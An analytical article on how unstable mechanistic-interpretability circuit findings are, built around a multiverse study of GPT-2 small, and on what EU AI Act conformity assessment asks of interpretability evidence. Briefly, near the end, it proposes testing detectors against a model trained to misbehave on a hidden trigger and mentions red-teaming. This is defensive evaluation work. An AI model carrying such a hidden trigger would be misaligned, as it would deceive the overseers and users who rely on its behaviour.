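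An analyst can switch off an edge by replacing its value with zero, an average, or the value from a corrupted prompt, and can corrupt the prompt in several ways. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that faithfulness scores are highly sensitive to apparently trivial differences in these choices. A score therefore reflects the analyst's choices as well as the circuit.

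### The multiverse study

Other fields use multiverse analysis to measure how much such choices matter. As *Approximation and Progressive Display of Multiverse Analyses* (2023) explains, researchers run every combination of reasonable choices and interpret the results together. Pre-registration, or committing to the choices before collecting data, stops researchers from picking whichever analysis gives the best result, but it doesn't show what other choices would have produced. *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2025) reran an earlier study in 3,072 ways, and only six reproduced all four of the original findings.

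*Explanation Multiplicity*, a preprint by Ajay Pravin Mahale dated 12 August 2026, combines the two methods. Mahale pre-registered a multiverse analysis of circuit discovery in GPT-2 small on the "Mary" task, varying seven settings whose options all came from published software. One of the seven search objectives crashed on every run, and he left it unrepaired because the software was part of what he was testing. The other six gave 15,840 combinations of settings, which he calls specifications.

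A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement of the kind a provider might file under Annex IV of the AI Act, which lists what technical documentation must contain. The main version gives the circuit's dominant layers (early, middle or late) and its size (sparse, moderate or distributed), so there are nine possible statements. Mahale did not use a language model for this step because variation in its output would have added to the variation he wanted to measure. Only 7,561 specifications produced a statement. In the rest, no circuit met the acceptance threshold.

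He summarises the disagreement with two numbers. The modal share is the share of specifications that give the most common statement. The flip rate *F* is the probability that two specifications picked at random give different statements:

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)},$$

where *N* is the number of specifications and *n*<sub>c</sub> is the number that give statement *c*. Suppose that six of ten specifications give "early layers" and four give "late layers". The modal share is 0.60. Of the 90 ordered pairs, 6 × 5 agree on "early" and 4 × 3 agree on "late", so *F* is 1 − 42/90, or 0.533.

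In the study, the flip rate was 73.2%, against a maximum of about 89% with nine possible statements. The most common statement, "early layers, distributed", accounted for 41.1% (the modal share). It contradicts the second most common, "late layers, sparse", which accounted for 28.5%.

Mahale then calculated what would happen if all analysts agreed on one setting and chose the others freely.

| Setting that everyone shares | Options | Flip rate |
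|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.732 |
| Metric for scoring the circuit | 4 | 0.594 |
| Way of switching edges off | 7 | 0.701 |
| Search objective | 6 | 0.702 |
| Threshold for accepting a circuit | 3 | 0.707 |
| Type of corrupted prompt | 4 | 0.709 |
| Prompt wording | 2 | 0.723 |
| Random seed | 5 | 0.731 |

Agreeing on the metric helps most but still leaves a flip rate of 59%. Mahale concludes that no single setting can fix the problem, and the table supports that.

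In his analysis, though, 79% of the variation in circuit size (on a log scale) comes from the interaction between the method of switching edges off and the type of corrupted prompt. Standardising both settings could therefore reduce this variation much more than you would expect from either row alone.

The last row is also easy to misread. The seed determines which prompts the analyst samples, and sharing it barely lowers the flip rate because the analysts still differ in everything else. An auditor would want to know how often the statement changes when two analysts differ only in the prompts they sample, but the table has no row for that case.

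### Large and small circuits

Circuit size results from the settings but matters more than any one of them. The threshold rule picked one of ten sizes between 10 and 10,000 edges. The average flip rate falls from 0.732 to 0.275 when only circuits of the same size are compared.

The disagreement between "early" and "late" also comes largely from differences in circuit size. All the circuits with 10,000 edges produce the same statement, and so do all those with 5,000. The published counts indicate that this statement is almost certainly "early layers, distributed" for both sizes. If so, these 2,692 circuits make up 87% of those with the most common statement. Of the remaining, smaller circuits, 68% would then point to late layers, 19% to early layers and 13% to middle layers, which is much better agreement than the headline figure suggests. A circuit with 10,000 edges contains nearly a third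 of the model's graph, so calling it "early" reveals little about where the behaviour comes from.

Size also affects the most quoted figure about the circuits themselves, that the median pair shares 4% of its edges. This figure is a Jaccard overlap, which is low whenever one set is much larger than the other. If a 10-edge circuit lies inside a 10,000-edge circuit, their overlap is 0.1%. Based on the published sizes, 47% of pairs differ so much in size that their overlap couldn't exceed 4% even if the larger circuit contained the smaller one. The low median therefore doesn't show that analysts found unrelated circuits. Overlap between circuits of the same size would be a better measure.

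### Comparison with random circuits

As a baseline, Mahale replaced every discovered circuit with the same number of random edges, and repeated this to create 1,000 random multiverses. The discovered circuits looked less stable than the random ones, with a flip rate of 0.732 against 0.677. He had predicted that the two would be indistinguishable.

The result reverses when circuits of the same size are compared, with an average flip rate of 0.2746 for discovered circuits and 0.4230 for random ones. The table shows five of the ten sizes.

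| Edges in circuit | Discovered circuits | Flip rate, discovered | Flip rate, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 0.454 | 0.733 |
| 200 | 199 | 0.512 | 0.637 |
| 500 | 236 | 0.426 | 0.142 |
| 2,000 | 312 | 0.571 | 0.000 |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

A random set of 1,000 or more edges touches every head and neuron block in the model, so it always produces the same statement. About 45% of the circuits are that large, and nearly half of each random multiverse therefore agrees automatically. This raises the random circuits' agreement in the pooled comparison. Also, only about 21% of the pairs in that comparison contain circuits of the same size.

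Mahale is therefore right not to treat the pooled direction as a finding. But even in the fairer comparison, discovered circuits are more stable than random ones only up to 200 edges. At 500, 1,000 and 2,000 edges they are less stable, because random circuits of those sizes can differ little or not at all from one another. The average of 0.2746 depends heavily on the smallest circuits, since more than half of the same-size pairs are pairs of 10-edge circuits.

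### A criterion for filing circuit evidence

Lan and colleagues argue that people who might rely on interpretability findings can't currently certify that they are valid. Mahale offers a rule meant to help. A provider would list the defensible settings, with a citation for each option, and publish the program that turns circuits into statements. It could file the most common statement if

$$\pi^* \ge 1 - \alpha,$$

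where π* is the modal share and α is the tolerated disagreement. The study tested tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20%. With a modal share of 41.1%, the main statement fails at all three. Mahale also tried five other versions, some less detailed and some addressed to a person affected by a decision rather than to the system's overseer. They all fail as well, though the simplest one reaches 72.9%.

The rule would stop a provider from running many analyses and filing the one it likes best, provided the settings are listed honestly. But it measures agreement, and analysts can agree on something false. In the study's own baseline, random circuits with 1,000 edges always produce the same statement, so their modal share is 1 and they pass at any tolerance. Even at 500 edges, a flip rate of 0.142 implies a modal share of at least 0.92. The protocol doesn't require a comparison with random circuits, and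 adding one would close this gap.

The result also depends on which settings the provider lists. In the earlier example, six of ten specifications give "early layers". If the provider adds 14 minor variants of those six and they all give the same answer, the modal share rises from 0.60 to 0.83 (20 of 24), enough to pass at a tolerance of 20%. Requiring citations makes this harder, but the literature contains many near-duplicates that a provider could cite.

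An honest provider faces the opposite risk, that a good method's answer may fail for lack of agreement if half the listed methods are bad. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) warns that poorly justified alternatives can hide real effects and that no multiverse is the "correct" one. Mahale counts it as an advantage that the regulator needn't decide which choice is correct. But somebody has to decide which choices are admissible, and that decision can change the answer. If a standard excluded circuits with 5,000 or more edges, the most common statement would change from "early layers, distributed" to "late layers, sparse".

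Vaguer statements pass more easily. For the overseer, naming only the layers raises the modal share from 41.1% to 47.9%. A statement that the behaviour "involves attention heads" would presumably reach 100% but give the overseer no useful information. A usable standard would therefore have to set a minimum level of detail as well as a tolerance.

The rule also leaves out specifications that produce no statement, even though an analyst whose settings yield no acceptable circuit hasn't confirmed what the others found. Counting those cases as failures to agree would lower the modal share from 41.1% to 19.6%.

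Finally, the study's two standards are inconsistent. It treats a flip rate above 0.20 as unstable, but a modal share of 0.80, which passes the filing rule at the loosest tolerance, implies a flip rate of at least 0.32. This affects one of Mahale's stronger-sounding results. When he removed size from the statement and compared only circuits of the same size, the flip rate was 0.27, which he describes as still above the threshold. But a two-way split with that flip rate has a modal share of 0.84, so it would pass the filing rule.

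### Whether different circuits are different mechanisms

Two circuits can share few edges and still do the same thing. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this with a copying task. The model sees a sequence of unrelated words, then the start of the same sequence again, and must supply the next word. They used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models, varying the words from rare to common.

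In the largest model, only 21–27% of edges appeared in all three circuits that Makou and colleagues extracted for the same kind of words. Yet each circuit worked about as well on the test data for the other two as on its own. Across the five models, edges that appeared only for rare words or only for common ones helped with other kinds of words 81–97% as much as with the kind for which ACDC had selected them, so they weren't specialised. They conclude that the search picks one of many interchangeable circuits. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small models to follow two rules that relied on different components, and the tests distinguished the two.

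If the same is true of GPT-2 small, the flip rate may only measure which of many equivalent circuits each analyst happened to find. Mahale calls this the strongest objection to his design. His reply is that his circuits don't succeed and fail on the same examples. Two of them agree on whether an example comes out right 60.3% of the time, but some of that agreement is chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

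$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected if the two circuits' errors were unrelated. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance. Mahale's circuits have a kappa of 0.015, which implies that chance alone would produce about 59.7% agreement. He concludes that the circuits aren't interchangeable.

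That conclusion is fair for the smallest circuits, but many of these hardly work. Circuits with 10 edges get only about half the examples right, whereas Makou and colleagues' circuits recovered at least 80% of the full model's accuracy in all but the smallest model. The difference may be partly due to the search method. Mahale used EAP and related methods. Makou and colleagues chose ACDC because, at the same size, circuits from an EAP variant recovered only 2–15% of the full model's accuracy in the larger models, compared with 79–99% for ACDC. Two circuits that fail at a task can easily fail in different ways, and this wouldn't show that the model has several mechanisms for doing the task.

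When circuits are accurate, a low kappa is weak evidence that they differ. In Makou and colleagues' four larger models, pairs of circuits agreed on 78–93% of examples. The circuits' average accuracies ranged from 88% to 96%, so they would agree on about 79–92% of examples even if their errors were unrelated. Kappa for those circuits might therefore also be close to zero, even though they passed the other tests of equivalence, which included running each circuit on data from other conditions and swapping internal activations between conditions. Mahale's study included no equivalent tests.

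The kappa may also be uninformative, because different seeds select different prompts and the paper doesn't report whether all the circuits were scored on a shared set. If they weren't, the kappa would be near zero regardless of what the circuits were doing.

Even if the circuits are interchangeable, the filing is still flawed, because an analyst who reports "late layers" is reporting whichever circuit the search happened to find. Makou and colleagues suggest extracting several circuits and keeping the edges that most of them share. In the four larger models, the edges that appeared in at least three of the five word conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuit's accuracy. *CIRCUS* (2026) applies a similar idea to analysts' settings, sorting edges into core, contingent and noise by how often they recur across settings. But those frequencies depend on which settings the analyst includes,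 as a modal share does.

An auditor should also check how the analyst tested a circuit. A common, more permissive test keeps every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit. Makou and colleagues found that using this test raised the apparent accuracy of the edges shared across all conditions by up to 85 percentage points.

### Noise and the lack of a unique answer

Circuits can differ because analysts have too little data or because several circuits would fit the data no matter how much they had. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured this instability and explained why the measurements can't show which cause is responsible.

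One study treats an edge's importance as a quantity to estimate. The analyst measures the effect of patching the edge on each prompt in a sample, averages the effects, and keeps the edges whose averages pass a cutoff. The effects vary a lot between prompts. For GPT-2 small, their standard deviation was often about half the mean when the researchers measured them exactly, and often larger than the mean when they approximated them with edge attribution patching (EAP).

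Suppose the standard deviation across prompts equals the mean, and two edges have true scores of 1.00 and 0.95. With 100 prompts, each average has a standard error of about 10%. If the errors are independent, the weaker edge will score higher about 36% of the time, and if the cutoff then falls between the two, the circuit will contain the wrong edge. With 10,000 prompts, the weaker edge would almost never score higher.

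Circuits from bootstrap samples of the same prompts had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.561 across three models and three tasks. When the prompts were paraphrased instead, the average overlap was 0.799. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if circuits from at least 100 bootstrap samples have an average overlap above 0.8, and 0.561 is well below that.

Changing the settings had larger effects. For a task in which a small Llama model must name a year later than the one in the prompt, two configurations produced circuits with 28 and 10 edges. Their overlap was 0.086, or three shared edges. The first circuit's answer differed from the full model's on 19% of inputs and the second's on 20%, so their error rates gave almost no basis for choosing between them.

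A quantity is non-identifiable if even unlimited data wouldn't determine it. An earlier study from the same group, which Makou and colleagues summarise, found this problem in toy networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. Several circuits reproduced the behaviour without error, a single circuit could have several valid interpretations, and the number of valid explanations grew rapidly with network size. Exhaustive checking isn't possible for a language model. Méloux and colleagues accept that the instability they measured is consistent with non-identifiability but doesn't prove it, since some of the instability could come from small samples or EAP's approximations.

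If noise causes the disagreement, a standard can require more prompts and exact measurements. If several circuits fit equally well, more data won't help, and the standard must either add a rule for choosing among them or settle for claims about what those circuits have in common. Most of the disagreement in the multiverse study remains when analysts use the same seed, so more prompts alone probably wouldn't remove it.

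### How much weight the multiverse study can bear

*Explanation Multiplicity* has one author, Mahale, and covers one small, old model and one task. Mahale pre-registered a replication on Pythia-160m, a model from a different family, but hadn't run it when he published the preprint. Larger models have more layers and components, and he says he can't predict whether the flip rate would rise or fall in them.

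The 52.3% of specifications that produced no circuit are a more immediate problem, because they were unevenly spread across metrics. Nearly all specifications using comprehensiveness, which measures how much performance drops when the circuit is removed, produced a circuit. The figure was only 22% for sufficiency, which measures how well the circuit performs alone. As a result, comprehensiveness accounts for 52% of the results instead of the planned 25%. The choice of metric is also the most influential setting, so a balanced sample could have given a noticeably different flip rate.

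The study is unusually open about its weaknesses. Mahale drafted an abstract for each possible outcome before the main run and published breakdowns by circuit size that undercut some of his pooled results. The exact 73.2% figure deserves little weight outside this grid, but the finding that defensible settings can lead to opposite statements doesn't depend on it.

Mahale also has a stake in the subject. *Causally Grounded Mechanistic Interpretability for LLMs with Faithful Natural-Language Explanations* (Mahale, March 2026) presented a method for turning circuits into written explanations. He also develops Glassbox, a toolkit that drafts Annex IV documentation from circuit analysis. Its project page describes it as "production-ready" near the top, but further down as an academic research project and "not a commercial product". The page also carries a warning that the toolkit's explainability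 grades rest on a single test prompt. The multiverse result is awkward for a tool of this kind, so self-interest is less likely to have produced the finding. But he could gain from the proposed filing rule by selling the calculation it requires as part of such a toolkit.

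## What conformity assessment under the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to describe the design in general terms, make outputs interpretable to the people who use them, and measure performance. None of its provisions on documentation, transparency, oversight or accuracy requires providers to identify a model's internal units. *Explanation Multiplicity* starts from a stronger premise than the Act's wording supports, that providers must document how a high-risk system reaches its decisions. It calls mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour, the obvious source of such evidence. On that reading, disagreement among analysts about a circuit would be a legal problem for anyone selling a high-risk system in Europe.

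The EU AI Act defines conformity assessment by reference to the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2, as shown in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act with the changes of July 2026. Those requirements, in Articles 8 to 15, cover risk management, data, documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy. An assessor has to judge the evidence against those articles.

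### Which systems are covered, and from when

A system can be high-risk under Annex III or Annex I of the Act. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as credit scoring, biometric identification and recruitment, so it covers a tool that ranks job applicants. Annex I lists product-safety laws. A system covered by one of these laws is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that must undergo third-party assessment. This would normally include a medical question-answering system sold as a medical device, because medical-device law requires most software that informs diagnosis or treatment to be assessed by a notified body.

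*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) postponed the requirements to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Its recitals attribute the delay to late standards and the late appointment of national authorities. Because no provider has to comply before December 2027, notified bodies have had little occasion to decide how much weight to give interpretability evidence.

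The requirements do not apply to systems placed on the market before the relevant date unless their design changes significantly afterwards. If one unit of a model was sold before that date, later units of the same model are also exempt. A company that sells its medical system in early 2028 and adds a hallucination alarm in 2029 would have to determine whether the alarm is a significant change. An alarm that blocks answers seems more likely to count as one than an alarm that only logs them. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

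Medical device providers could still end up with fewer requirements to meet. The July regulation requires the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where product laws already give equivalent protection, so that providers can skip the matching parts of Articles 9 to 15.

### What each provision asks for

In the table, a deployer is the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital or an employer.

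| Provision | What it asks for | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Annex IV, point 2(b) | General logic, main design choices, what the system optimises for, expected output quality | Account of the design, with no duty to name internal units |
| Annex IV, point 2(e) | Assessment of oversight measures, including help for deployers in interpreting outputs | Usable output information |
| Annex IV, point 2(g) | Test procedures, test data, metrics, and dated and signed reports | Measured performance |
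| Article 13 | Operation transparent enough for deployers to interpret and use outputs, plus instructions | Usable output information and declared performance |
| Article 14 | Means for people to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and override it | Usable output information |
| Article 15 | Appropriate and consistent accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Measured performance |
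| Article 86 | An explanation, from the deployer, of the system's role and the main elements of a decision | Usable information about one decision |

*Article 13*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires enough transparency for the deployer to interpret the output and use it appropriately. A doctor can act on a warning that an answer is probably false, especially if the instructions state how often such warnings are wrong, but can't act on a list of 500 neurons. The closest the article comes to requiring explanations is that the instructions must describe, where applicable, the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. This provision doesn't oblige providers to build that ability into systems that lack it.

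Article 14 mentions interpretation tools and methods only as examples of what can help an overseer interpret an output correctly. A detector could be such a tool, but so could a display of the passages a system retrieved before answering, which requires no access to activations.

Article 15 requires systems to perform consistently throughout their life in accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It does not require a detector to keep reading the same neurons, so two versions that read entirely different ones could both satisfy it if they catch the same share of errors. If new kinds of questions make a detector less accurate, it could violate the article even though its neurons have not changed.

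Article 86 requires the deployer to explain a particular decision to the person it affects. It lies outside Section 2 and is not part of conformity assessment. A rejected loan applicant, for example, wants to know how much the system's output counted and which facts about them mattered, and they can't learn either from a description such as "late layers, sparse". The July regulation did not postpone Article 86, so on its face the article has applied since August 2026. Its present effect is unclear, however, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not yet apply.

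A detector's test results fit best under point 2(g) of *Annex IV* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), which requires the file to include test logs, the main characteristics of the validation and test data, and the metrics for accuracy and robustness. Point 3 adds the accuracy for specific groups of people and the overall accuracy expected for the intended purpose. Point 4 requires the provider to explain why the chosen metrics suit the system. A provider who reports only an AUROC for an alarm would struggle to do this, because AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds and the hospital will run the alarm at only one.

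The Act also defines validation data as data used to evaluate and tune a trained system, and testing data as data used to independently confirm its expected performance before sale. Choosing a detector's neurons, layers and thresholds is a form of tuning, so the cases that guided those choices can't also provide the independent test. The best layer's score on the cases used to pick it isn't a test result in the Act's sense.

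### Whether the Act calls for mechanistic evidence

The argument that it does rests mainly on the phrase "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms" in point 2(b). In a hand-written program, the logic is in the rules its programmers wrote. A language model's designers chose its architecture and training method, but training set the weights that determine its answers. One could argue that a description of the architecture therefore leaves out the most important part of the logic.

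The rest of the sentence supports the opposite reading, because it lists the general logic as part of the "design specifications", alongside design choices, their rationale and the trade-offs made. A provider decided or assumed these things, whereas an analyst finds hallucination neurons, or believes they have found them, after training. The word "general" is also hard to reconcile with a duty to trace one behaviour to particular units.

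A later phrase in point 2(b), which *Explanation Multiplicity* doesn't quote, gives the mechanistic reading more support. The provider must describe "the relevance of the different parameters". In machine learning, "parameters" usually means weights, so a literal reading would require an account of billions of them, which no provider could give. The phrase comes directly after what the system is "designed to optimise for", so it more plausibly refers to the factors and settings that the designers chose, though the wording is ambiguous.

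Mahale also relies on point 2(e), but he quotes only the duty to assess the technical measures needed to facilitate the interpretation of outputs. The sentence continues with "by the deployers" and refers to the instructions for use, so the point concerns whether a hospital or an employer can make sense of what the system produces. Mahale uses this point as the basis for a program that turns circuits into statements for the overseer. Those statements give layers and circuit size, neither of which would help an overseer interpret an output.

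Mahale's filing rule has a similar problem. He writes that circuit evidence fails at every tolerance a conformity assessment body would plausibly accept. But the Act sets no tolerance for disagreement between analysts, and no standard for it exists yet, so the tolerances he tested are only proposals.

The case for expecting mechanistic evidence is stronger for some files. Article 11 makes Annex IV a minimum and requires the documentation to demonstrate that the system complies. If a provider's argument for compliance depends on something inside the model, such as an edit to certain neurons that supposedly prevents dangerous answers, the provider has to support that argument. The Commission must also issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, and it could interpret "general logic" more strictly there. As currently worded, though, the Act permits mechanistic evidence but does not require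 it.

### Internal control and notified bodies

The procedure depends on the type of system.

| System | Procedure | Outside assessor before sale |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III, points 2 to 8, such as recruitment and credit scoring | Internal control (Annex VI) | No |
| Biometric system whose provider has fully applied harmonised standards | Provider chooses Annex VI or Annex VII | Only under Annex VII |
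| Biometric system without such standards | Annex VII | Yes |
| Product under Annex I, such as a medical device | The product law's own procedure, with the AI Act's requirements added | Usually |

*Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* (Springlex, 2024) sets out three steps for internal control. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17, examines its technical documentation against the requirements, and checks that its development process and its monitoring after sale match the documentation. Nobody outside the company sees the evidence at this stage. If a maker of recruitment software includes a weak claim about bias neurons in its documentation, an official investigating a complaint may be the first person to question it.

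VDE, a German engineering association that also tests products, explains that biometric systems need the Annex VII procedure when harmonised standards or common specifications aren't available. Delays to the standards therefore make these providers more likely to need a notified body. The July regulation affects some Annex I products similarly. Where a product law lets manufacturers avoid third-party assessment by applying harmonised standards, they can do so only if they have also applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements.

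The July regulation makes the EU's AI Office responsible for any required third-party assessment of a high-risk system when the same company or corporate group develops both the system and the general-purpose model it is based on. The Commission must entrust the work to notified bodies acting on its behalf. Annex I products are exempt from this rule, so it mainly concerns biometric systems that companies build on their own models.

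Notified bodies may assess only the types of system for which a member state has designated them. A new Annex XIV lists the codes used in designation, including one for each product law and one for generative AI. The codes describe products and technologies, not methods of testing. Designation under the codes for medical devices and generative AI therefore doesn't show that a notified body has ever fitted a probe.

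### What an assessor can ask to see

Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the notified body examines the technical documentation and, where relevant, gets full access to the training, validation and test data. It can require further evidence or tests. If it isn't satisfied with the provider's tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself.

A notified body may request access to the trained model, including its relevant parameters, only after it has exhausted all other reasonable means of verifying conformity and found them insufficient, and it must give reasons for the request. Intellectual-property and trade-secret law still applies. An interpretability detector needs the model's activations, which an assessor can usually compute only by running the model with access to its weights. A notified body therefore can't begin by probing a provider's model as a routine check.

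Asking for further tests is easier. Suppose a provider claims in its documentation that 500 named neurons carry the signal its hallucination detector uses. The notified body can ask for the same detector's results on a few hundred random sets of 500 neurons from the same layer, or for the neuron lists from 100 bootstrap samples. The provider already has the activations and can run both tests without handing over the model. A random baseline is therefore one of the easiest things an assessor could request, though the request has to serve the assessment of a legal requirement.

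The July regulation extends the Annex VII provisions on data access, further tests and model access to Annex I products, so a notified body assessing a medical device has these powers too. After certification, the body reviews changes that could affect compliance and carries out periodic audits, in which it may test the system again.

Providers who use internal control can face similar questions after sale. For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can order a company to provide access to its AI system and explain it, and can appoint independent experts and auditors. The provision granting this power doesn't repeat Annex VII's condition that other means must have failed first. However, the Act attaches a similar condition to source code, and a company asked for activations would probably argue that the condition should cover them too.

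### Where the standards stand

A harmonised standard turns a broad legal requirement into technical steps. Once the EU has published a standard's reference in the Official Journal, a provider that applies the standard is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC are writing the standards for the AI Act.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith et al., 2026) describes the state of the draft standards in early 2026. The draft on quality management, prEN 18286, had completed its public enquiry in January. Six others had not entered theirs, including prEN 18228 on risk management, prEN 18229-1 on logging, transparency and human oversight, and prEN 18229-2 on accuracy and robustness. CEN and CENELEC aimed to finish in the last quarter of 2026 and had decided to publish the six most delayed drafts directly after a positive enquiry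 vote.

The two parts of prEN 18229 matter most for the question of baselines and stable units. Confidentiality rules kept outsiders from examining the drafts at that stage, so Nannini and colleagues describe only their scope. None of the titles they list refers to interpretability methods, random baselines or the stability of selected units. The clauses may still cover these topics, and the transparency part could well discuss explanation tools.

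Nannini and colleagues work around the confidentiality by starting from the articles and asking what any standard implementing them would have to cover. The same approach gives a fairly clear answer here. A standard for Article 15 must cover metrics, test data and errors under changed conditions, but it could do so without mentioning which neurons a detector reads. A standard for Articles 13 and 14 must cover whether people can interpret outputs, and would need a rule on stable units only if it allowed providers to present such units as the explanation.

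The open draft, prEN 18286, is less technical. It sets requirements for a quality management system, and a medical-device maker can build them into the system it already runs, according to ELOT, the Greek standards body. The draft could still catch a careless claim about a detector, because Article 17 makes the provider's testing and validation procedures part of the quality system. Another draft, prEN 18285, will give a framework for conformity assessment itself, according to VDE.

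Two technical specifications are closer to the subject of interpretability detectors. ISO/IEC TS 6254 describes approaches to making AI systems explainable to stakeholders, and ETSI TS 104 008 covers continuous assessment, which repeats checks while a system is in use. Neither is a harmonised standard, so following them gives no presumption of conformity. Under point 7 of Annex IV, a provider that hasn't applied harmonised standards must describe its own solutions and list the other standards and specifications it has used, which could include these two.

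### A detector in the documentation

A provider that writes "hallucinations arise in these neurons" in its technical documentation claims more than point 2(b) requires, which brings little legal benefit and some risk. The notified body can ask for evidence, and the Act allows fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information given in reply to a request. If a provider's 500 selected neurons perform no better than randomly chosen ones, it would be safer to write that the alarm reads a signal from layer 17 and to report how well the alarm works.

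Toolkits for generating this part of the file already exist, including Mahale's Glassbox. However, Glassbox comes with a warning that its grades are based on a single test prompt, which removes most of its value to a provider. Annex IV requires test data with their main characteristics, suitable metrics and signed reports, and a grade from one prompt can't provide these.

In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with compliance and development staff at the bank Intesa Sanpaolo to turn Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV into guiding questions for providers of recruitment systems. The resulting toolkit has a more modest aim: it helps a provider collect evidence but doesn't generate an explanation of the model. Consistent with that aim, they say that meeting the technical requirements is only a first level of conformity, because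 organisational procedures matter too, and they leave empirical evaluation of the toolkit to future work.

### A detector as a safeguard

A detector that runs inside the product becomes part of what the assessor examines. It may also have its own legal status as a safety component. Under the July regulation, a component fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety. An alarm meant to stop doctors from acting on false answers fits that definition well. A supplier can't avoid this status by calling the alarm a convenience feature, because a system whose failure would endanger health still counts as a safety component.

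The relevant evidence is the alarm's performance at its working threshold on the questions the hospital's staff will ask. The documentation and instructions for the Llama detector should therefore include its many false alarms and its weaker results on a different kind of question. If the safeguard edits activations, the test reports should also cover the edited system, including any correct answers that the edit makes wrong.

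The provider should also plan for refitting. The Act treats a change after sale as a substantial modification if the provider didn't foresee it in the initial assessment and it affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Point 2(f) of Annex IV lets providers describe planned changes in advance, and the measures that will keep the system compliant. A provider that expects to refit its alarm every six months could set out the procedure, the test set and the minimum performance there. The documentation also includes the plan for monitoring after sale, which is the natural place to explain how the provider will detect a drop in the alarm's accuracy.

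### A detector as a test instrument

An assessor who runs a detector on another organization's model is using it as a laboratory uses an instrument. The AI Act doesn't specify how notified bodies should validate such a method, but ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, is a useful guide. It requires laboratories to validate non-standard methods and methods they developed themselves, and interpretability detectors fall into these categories.

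Machine-learning papers often use three of the standard's terms loosely. Repeatability is how closely results agree when the same team repeats a measurement with the same procedure and equipment over a short time. Reproducibility is how closely results agree when different laboratories make the same measurement with their own staff and equipment. Measurement uncertainty is a stated range within which the true value can reasonably lie, given everything known to affect the result.

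Running a fixed detector twice on the same stored activations gives the same answer, so its repeatability looks perfect, but this reveals almost nothing. A better check draws fresh questions each time. If *s*<sub>r</sub> is the standard deviation of results within one laboratory and *s*<sub>L</sub> the standard deviation between laboratories, then the reproducibility standard deviation is

$$s_R = \sqrt{s_r^2 + s_L^2}.$$

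Suppose laboratories measure the share of hallucinated answers an alarm catches, and *s*<sub>r</sub> is 2 percentage points and *s*<sub>L</sub> is 3. Then *s*<sub>R</sub> is 3.6 points. Two laboratories' results should differ by less than about 2.8 times that, or 10 points, in 95% of cases. One could report 85% and the other 94% without either having made a mistake. An assessor checking a supplier's claim of 90% needs to know how much results vary between laboratories before declaring a failure.

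Even one laboratory's result has an uncertainty that comes from the number of cases. If an alarm catches 90% of 208 hallucinated answers, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{208}} = 0.021,$$

and the usual expanded uncertainty, twice the standard error, is about 4 points. This leaves out errors in the labels, differences between hospitals, and the type of graphics processor, which changed the feature lists in the study of fine-tuning. A full uncertainty budget would estimate each of these and combine them.

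These calculations work for a number such as recall, but not for a list of neurons, which has no standard deviation. A laboratory could reproduce an alarm's recall to within a few points even if every other laboratory found different neurons. It would then have validated the measurement of recall but not the list. The laboratory therefore has to state what it is measuring before it starts.

Validation can also cover selectivity, the ability to respond to the target and not to something that accompanies it. A chemist checks that a test for one drug doesn't react to a similar one. For the Meditron detector, the factor to rule out is the type of exam question, which alone predicted errors almost as well as the probe did. Chemists also add a known amount of a substance to a sample and measure how much of it the test recovers. An assessor can similarly check whether a detector flags a model trained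 to misbehave on a hidden trigger. Without such a check, a negative result may mean only that the detector is insensitive.

### General-purpose models

Conformity assessment applies to high-risk systems, and the Act regulates general-purpose models separately. Nannini and colleagues explain that when a high-risk system is built on another company's model, the model's developer must meet the Act's chapter on general-purpose models and the system's provider must meet the high-risk requirements. Among model developers, those whose models pose systemic risk have the heaviest duties, including evaluating the models with state-of-the-art methods. Models with systemic risk include those trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

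The Code of Practice of July 2025 gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories should run rigorous evaluations but are fairly free to choose the method, such as benchmarks, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) or experiments with human users. They should also give evaluators adequate access to the model, which can include activations and gradients. Evaluators can therefore use white-box tests, which look inside the model, but the code doesn't require signatories to explain a risk in terms of internal units.

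The code calls for evaluations to be internally valid, externally valid and reproducible. Internal validity involves controlling for confounding factors, which gives evaluators a reason to run random baselines. Reproducibility in the code means getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions, which is a weaker standard than a laboratory's. A neuron list produced with a fixed seed meets this standard even if every other seed gives a different list.

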